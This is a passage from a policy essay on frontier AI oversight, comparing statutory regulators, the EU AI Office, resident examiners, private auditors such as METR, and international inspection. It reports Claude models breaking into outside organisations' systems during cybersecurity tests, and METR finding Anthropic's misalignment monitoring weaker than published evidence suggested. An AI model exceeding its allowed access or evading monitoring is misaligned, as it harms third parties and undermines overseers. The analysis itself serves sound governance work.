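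The most serious suspicion is that officials used export controls to punish Anthropic for defying them. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel it. The administration says Anthropic had received a warning from a credible partner and put its consumer product ahead of safety. Others thought Anthropic had invited the response. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told his followers that he could not tell whether he was seeing a campaign against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

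His uncertainty is hard to resolve without a published standard. If there were one, an outsider could compare the bypass with it and see whether Anthropic had received the same treatment as anyone else. That comparison would also benefit an administration acting in good faith. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute. For now, it is working under commitments, knowing that the Commerce Secretary can bring the controls back if he judges that it has broken them.

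## Giving the power to a civilian regulator created by statute

The June order that took Fable 5 offline applied no published standard, and Anthropic would have had few grounds to challenge it in court. Supporters of a civilian regulator want Congress to decide in advance what the government may demand from AI developers, when it may block a model and how a developer can object. The executive would still carry out the law, but within limits set by Congress.

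### What a statute would add

With published rules, every developer, including a start-up, would know what standard it has to meet. The definitions in the law would also matter. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft law behind one of the current bills starts by defining terms such as "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer". If a law of this kind allowed the government to block only models that posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have argued in court that the flaw Amazon found did not qualify.

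Companies could also challenge a new AI regulator's orders in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, unless Congress said otherwise. The Act lets a company ask a judge to set aside an agency's order if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, and to suspend the order while the case is pending. Most export control decisions are not open to such lawsuits.

Congress could question the regulator in public, change its budget or rewrite its powers. These options would help whether the regulator was too weak or too harsh. If a dangerous model passed the regulator's tests, an official would have been responsible for stopping it, and there would be a record of that official's reasons for letting it through.

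### Three American proposals

Three serious proposals were before Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state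 laws in place. Obernolte has not joined the new version, but the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. A day earlier, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published draft text of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties.

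| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No general licence | Government must approve the model | Evaluators test it, and it must meet government standards |
| How the government blocks a model | Order against a dangerous model | Refusing approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary |

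Independent verification organisations are private bodies that check developers' work on the government's behalf.

The difference between a licence and a power to block is clearest when the regulator falls behind. Under MONITOR, an untested model has to wait, so delay hurts the developer and its customers. If the government can only block releases, a developer can release a model that officials have not properly examined, which puts the public at risk. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but a developer under MONITOR would know that it needed permission.

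The proposals differ less over documentation. The July version of FRONTIER covered audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The SAFE sponsors' outline, published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes incident reports and written safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they manage serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish such frameworks. SAFE stands out because its evaluators could see what the documents leave out, including unreleased models that a company uses internally.

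The Fable dispute shows how the three proposals differ. Under MONITOR, Anthropic would have needed approval before the release on 9 June. Amazon's bypass came to light later, so the government would have had to decide whether to withdraw that approval. Under FRONTIER, a private verifier would have examined the bypass, and officials would have had to justify using their power to block. Under SAFE, evaluators already on site could have tried to reproduce the bypass the same day. The Commerce Secretary could then have issued an emergency order, which Jacobs says is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic's tests suggest this model may not have met that standard.

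Jacobs' office promises "due process", and developers could challenge orders in court under any of the three proposals unless the final law removed the ordinary right to sue an agency. But a developer blocked in an emergency would normally get its hearing afterwards, and an appeal helps much less if the damage is already done. Eighteen days is very fast for a court, but in June it was long enough for a competitor to prepare a launch.

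SAFE is the only proposal aimed directly at the speed of AI development. The regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but they are an imperfect substitute. If the regulator let a developer double its training compute each year, and better methods each year cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, the developer's effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

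SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without being told to, the victim could sue the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June commentary on an earlier blueprint for AI regulation, argued that liability would give the other duties consequences, and that turning the principle into a workable standard would be the hardest part.

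The emergency powers in SAFE would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the President signed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. Its supporters therefore cannot know who would be in charge of the regulator when most of its powers took effect.

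### The European AI Office

The European Union already has a civilian regulator for frontier models in the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, including its bans on certain kinds of surveillance.

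No developer needs the office's approval to release a model. The process has five stages:

1. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 operations.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information. It has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or if there may be a serious risk across the EU, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other means, including the source code.
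4. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

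These powers are four months old, so their design is easier to judge than their results. The Commission's enforcement of its rules for online platforms gives some idea of the likely pace. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. A case of the same length against an AI developer, opened in August 2026, would end in August 2028. The Commission could get results sooner by accepting a developer's promises and making them binding.

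The office can take an American model off the European market, but it has no practical way to stop a company from using that model in its own laboratory in California. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### What permanent examiners could see

The AI Office mostly questions AI companies from outside, whereas Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors within them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners modelled on those at large banks and nuclear power plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons production.

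The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them an office and access to every area open to regular employees. Staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can therefore walk into the control room at three in the morning and see whether the operators are following written procedures.

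Permanent teams of government examiners monitor large American banks. They read internal reports, meet managers and test how the bank measures its risks. Much of what they find stays confidential, which lets them raise problems early without starting a panic among depositors but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners.

An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly read the logs of a training run, ask an engineer why a test failed, or attend the meeting where the company decides on a release. This would reveal problems that even an accurate periodic report can miss.

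One such problem is selective testing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a safety test, perhaps because the result depends on how the testers phrase their questions. If the company runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. A report that mentioned only a successful test would be accurate but misleading. An examiner who saw all ten results would typically find about eight failures.

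Periodic inspections can also miss short lapses. If engineers switch off a safeguard for three weeks to fix a fault, an inspector who visits on one random day each quarter has about a 23 per cent chance of arriving while it is off. A permanent examiner would have 15 working days to notice, but would still have to check the safeguard.

### How closeness can lead to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It rarely requires bribery, because an examiner who spends years in one company makes friends there, depends on its staff for explanations and may hope to work for it later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him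 that capture had set in within three weeks.

Nuclear regulators can also be swayed by the interests of the companies they oversee. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked at the plant while the damage developed. NRC staff had suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision.

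Even a large team can miss what a company hides. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners from one agency on its premises in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports and that the examiners had not noticed for months. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, supervisors did find serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's review criticised them for not forcing the bank to fix the problems. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

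These failures suggest that permanent examiners need someone elsewhere to check their judgement and act on their findings. They do not show that distant supervision works better, since an outside inspector would probably have known even less. The NRC also moves resident inspectors to new sites after several years, but an AI regulator would soon run out of new places to send people because there are only about five frontier developers.

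Capture can also begin while Congress is writing the law. In October *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Lawmakers need technical advice, and much of the expertise is in the companies. But Amodei had publicly called for the government to have the power to block models, so the draft is a reason to read a company's legislative text as carefully as its public statements.

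### Finding enough experts

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release requirement is only as strong as the regulator's capacity, and that the regulator would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every new frontier model. Hiring those staff could be hard, because the people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one.

However, the institute argues that with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors from scratch. If each developer had 20 resident evaluators and a central office employed another 100 people to check their work, the regulator would need 200 staff. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer. The developers could pay through fees, as nuclear plants do for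 most of the NRC's work.

Computing power would add to the cost, but evaluators should not have to ask a company for it as a favour. Recruiting evaluators is a harder problem. Banning them from working at AI companies for some years after they leave is the obvious protection against capture, but it would discourage many of the best candidates, who might see a few years in government as a step in their careers. Higher pay could partly make up for this, as could hiring academics who want to return to a university.

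### Slow rules and fast models

The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average to make. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. Andrew Freedman of Fathom endorsed the July FRONTIER bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing private verifiers to keep the standards up to date.

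A statute can avoid some of this delay by setting out the regulator's powers and leaving the technical details to the regulator. Congress could write the lasting parts into law, such as the regulator's right to test a model, the grounds for blocking it and the developer's right to a hearing. The regulator could revise its tests through guidance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazard levels with safeguards for each. A scale written that quickly would contain mistakes, but the regulator could correct them as it learned more.

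Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress wants the regulator to cover new dangers, it has to grant that authority clearly. A law kept vague for flexibility might leave the regulator in court for years.

Passing the law may take longer than writing the rules. Congress can occasionally move quickly. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* observed that FRONTIER went from a 269-page draft to a bill in seven weeks. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that agreement was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. All three proposals will have to start again in January, and the new Democratic majorities would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

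### Political control of the regulator

All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President can fire at will. The same department shut down Fable, and its AI testing centre already reports informally to the White House. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary a clearer legal basis for blocking a model, which could make abuse easier if courts were reluctant to question claims about national security.

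Congress could create a separate commission instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Yet Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without giving a public reason. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let him remove members of two other independent bodies while they challenged their dismissals in court. A commission would still make political interference more visible, because the President would have to dismiss a member instead of giving instructions privately.

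A statute offers some protection even when the regulator is loyal to the President. The government would have to give reasons that a judge could check against the law. If the regulator became too lenient, stronger state laws would still apply. But state laws cannot protect a company from unfair treatment by the federal government, so the company would depend mainly on the courts.

European regulators face political pressure too. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies, so an official deciding whether to restrict an American model would know that doing so might lead to tariffs on European exports.

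### Constitutional limits on inspection and disclosure

The Fourth Amendment, which reformers invoke against warrantless surveillance, also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. Inspectors could get one fairly easily, without evidence of a violation, by showing that they had chosen the business under a reasonable, neutral plan.

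The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels. AI companies would be hard to add because they have so little history of federal regulation. Congress could instead let a developer object to a judge before handing over records or admitting inspectors. It could also make access a condition of a licence, as it does for nuclear plants. MONITOR includes a licence and SAFE includes resident evaluators, so a law that combined them might be more likely to survive a court challenge than SAFE alone.

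Reporting duties raise a First Amendment problem, because the government generally may not force people to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, because the judges thought it made companies give opinions about lawful speech. Courts would be more likely to uphold an AI regulator's demand for facts, such as the amount of training compute, the results of a test or the details of an incident. A forecast of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and a developer might refuse to make one.

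Developers could also argue that the government was taking their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company objected when a federal agency used and disclosed its test data. The Supreme Court rejected the claim for data the company had submitted knowing the agency might do this, but not for data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. So Congress can demand a great deal of information from developers if it states in advance what the regulator may do with it and the regulator keeps to those terms.

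Resident evaluators with an employee's access to an AI company might also be able to read users' conversations, which OpenAI releases to American police only with a search warrant or its equivalent. Evaluators can usually test a model with their own questions, so a law could require a judge's approval before they read users' records. This rule would make some misuse harder to investigate, but without it, other agencies might ask evaluators for conversations that the agencies could not lawfully demand themselves.

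## Leaving the power with companies and independent auditors

A private auditor could inspect a frontier model without handing the developer's secrets, or its users' conversations, to the government. This is a large part of the case for leaving monitoring to the companies and the specialists they hire. The other part is skill, since the engineers who built a model know where its records are and what they mean, and many of the outsiders who can test one well work for a few specialist organisations. Companies and auditors can also change a test as soon as someone finds a flaw in it, whereas federal rules often take years to write.

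Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish everything. Some of what it knows about its models would help attackers, and some, such as details of its training and computing, would help competitors. So the company lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the outsiders, so it needs to know who chose them, what they saw and what happens if they object.

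### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The signatories, whom Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord calls for four layers of control:

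1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors hears from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

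Under this scheme, the reports go to the board, not to the public or the government. How much the last layer adds depends on who controls the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who insist on an expensive fix.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists what they agreed:

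| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee, which will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

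The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that hired one on December 31 and received no report in 2027 would still have met the deadline. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that missed the deadline would face no penalty under the accord. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but this is an indirect way to enforce a safety audit.

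The White House AI task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine brokers and expel them from the business. But FINRA is supervised by a government agency and gets its power from a federal law that makes most brokers join. Without such a law, an AI body could expel a member, but the member could keep building models.

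### How California will certify auditors

Nobody currently certifies the auditors that the six companies are hiring. California plans to certify some under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) names Fathom as the source of SB 813. Fathom's Andrew Freedman also endorsed the July FRONTIER bill.

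Both laws give the job to the state's Government Operations Agency. The details below come from the final texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Designated IVO | Registered AI auditor |
| Timing | Agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register opens by 1 January 2029 |
| Who needs it | Nobody, but it shows recognised expertise | Anyone who sells a "covered" audit from 2029 |
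| How to get it | Show expertise, sound methods and independence | Pay a fee, describe methods and follow rules of conduct |
| How to lose it | Suspension or termination by the agency | Removal, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |

A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to test a new model for biological risks before employees could use it, an auditor could compare the test date with the date employees first got access. The auditor must report the results, any weaknesses and possible remedies, and whether the developer followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also disclose any gaps in the evidence or access they had.

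AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report to the developer, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which helps if somebody later questions the audit. But this also creates a second store of sensitive records outside the company, which an investigator might be able to subpoena. Hiring a private auditor therefore makes it harder for the government to obtain a developer's secrets, but doesn't rule it out.

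Under SB 813, an agency certifies auditors rather than models. An applicant proposes the tests and measurements it will use, and the agency judges whether the applicant has the expertise and independence to use them. The agency's procedures for withdrawing certification must account for dishonest reports or applications, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow proper standards, and other conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence.

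No developer has to hire an IVO. The main legal benefit of an audit comes in lawsuits over harm from an AI model, where an audit under a standard identified by the agency counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The law also encourages the agency to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere, so one audit might meet several sets of requirements.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. Without the presumption, a rigorous audit that halved the chance of an accident would save it $50 million, and a lenient audit that prevented nothing would save it nothing. If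 certification also halved a victim's chance of winning, the rigorous audit would save $75 million and the lenient one $50 million, so the developer would gain only $25 million from choosing the rigorous audit. Dropping the presumption greatly weakened the incentive to seek a lenient auditor, but also the incentive to get certified at all.

### METR inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

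Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

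Preparing for outside scrutiny had already exposed a failure in Anthropic's own search for incidents. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

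The first stage of that search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If six METR employees each read 200 transcripts a day for 230 days a year, they would need 33 years to read the flagged ones alone. Outside evaluators would therefore have to search the records with AI and check a sample by hand. If they used Claude, they would be relying partly on the system they were examining.

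### What METR concluded and what the public could not see

METR's first review after the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report and did not use the new access. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

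METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low-risk finding is much less reassuring than it first appears, because the main reason for it will weaken as models improve.

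Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would therefore have overrated its monitoring. METR could correct that impression, but readers could not check the examples themselves.

Greater access led to more redactions in a study METR published on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had shared extensive private data for the study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence behind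 them. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, disagrees with Anthropic on an important point. It accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In May, before it had staff at the company, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

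### Who chooses and pays the auditor

These public disagreements are the best answer to critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent, is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. On independence, he quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. These ties have not stopped METR from disagreeing publicly with Anthropic, but we can't tell from its reviews whether it would have been harsher without them.

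Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude to large companies. An unfavourable audit could hurt both firms' sales. AB 1405 will bar an auditor from conducting a covered audit if it has a business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and a partnership of this kind seems a good test of that rule.

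The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients for income. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it could have lost both by refusing to approve the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous debts.

Under California's SB 813, a developer can pay an IVO a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor next time. An auditor that charges $5 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years has $50 million at stake when it decides how critical to be. An earlier version of the state's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only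 while they are working on it.

One remedy is to have someone other than the audited company assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

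An AI fund could work in much the same way, with each developer contributing according to its size. But the auditors' work would be harder to check. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. Few organisations are qualified to do the audits, and conflicts of interest would rule out some of them for particular developers. If the developers controlled the fund through their own self-regulatory organisation, they would also be collectively choosing their own auditors again.

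Liability could help too. Investors can sue accountants over some misleading audits, and lawmakers could let people harmed by an AI model sue an auditor that recklessly approved its safeguards. But an AI accident could cost billions of dollars, far more than a non-profit like METR could pay, so liability might drive away small auditors without fully compensating victims. Legislators could cap the damages or require auditors to carry insurance. Making developers liable mostly avoids this problem, because they have more money and would want auditors who find faults before anyone sues.

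### Access by consent

METR's reviews of Anthropic over thirteen months show how much the terms can change:

| Review | What METR used | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by models | Unredacted drafts and other private material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 before release | Ordinary software access, 38 difficult tasks and a little private information | Could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities |
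| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Agreed that the risk was low, but criticised the evidence |
| November 2026, automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the June test, which METR (2026) describes as preliminary, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no earlier public model had. METR thought the model probably still couldn't run long research projects reliably by itself, but said it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit on the model's abilities through testing alone.

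Other developers have sometimes agreed to similar scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic. It examined whether the companies might lose control of AI agents operating inside them. But a company that consents to one study can refuse the next, and it has most reason to refuse when it has something to hide. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, do not need the bank's consent.

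Contracts could discourage developers from refusing access to auditors. A developer could commit to several years of access and let the auditor announce any refusal or early termination. METR already has the right to reveal that Anthropic has removed evidence, and a similar right covering access would at least let outsiders see when scrutiny had stopped. A law could go further and require access, while leaving the work to private auditors.

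### Auditors who cannot stop a release

METR published its June findings on the day Anthropic released Mythos 5. Its November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models from 15 July, 113 days earlier, which is slightly longer than a 100-day training run. Such reviews can influence the next model, but they come too late to affect the release of the one they describe. Amodei's pledge would have evaluators verify, report and help assess, but it does not give them a veto.

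A developer could voluntarily promise not to release a model until its auditor approved it. Insurers or large customers could also require that approval before doing business with the developer. These arrangements would be weaker the less a company needed outside money or customers. The company and its auditor could also agree to change the contract when a competitor was about to release something better.

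Congress could make an auditor's refusal legally binding, but doing so would run into a constitutional limit on giving government power to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before a government agency had reviewed the decision, because the firm was likely to win its argument that FINRA had too much unsupervised power. A private auditor with the final say over a model would probably face the same challenge. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills avoid this problem by having private organisations test the models while the government decides whether to block them.

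## Giving the power to an international body

American and Chinese auditors and regulators have no authority over data centres in each other's countries. If the two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would need to know that the other was complying. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

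Suppose a country would gain 10 points from a joint slowdown, compared with carrying on as now, but would lose 30 if it slowed down alone. It can expect to gain from slowing down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to comply. A promise is unlikely to give Washington and Beijing that much confidence in each other, but inspections might.

An international monitor could also be fairer to foreigners, because a national one answers to a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos in June, a French hospital or an Indian bank had no say in the decision.

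Rivals can also check each other directly, without an international body. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory from outside, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the inspectors could weigh and scan departing vehicles but not enter the plants. An international body is more useful to countries that have no spy satellites and could not demand an inspection on their own. The two leading countries would also want someone to check companies in third countries.

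### How nuclear inspections work

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the agency check. The process has four parts:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and reports any changes.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They count and weigh material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
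3. If the country has accepted an Additional Protocol, inspectors can also look for undeclared material elsewhere, often at a day's notice.
4. If the agency's 35-country Board of Governors finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. It has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

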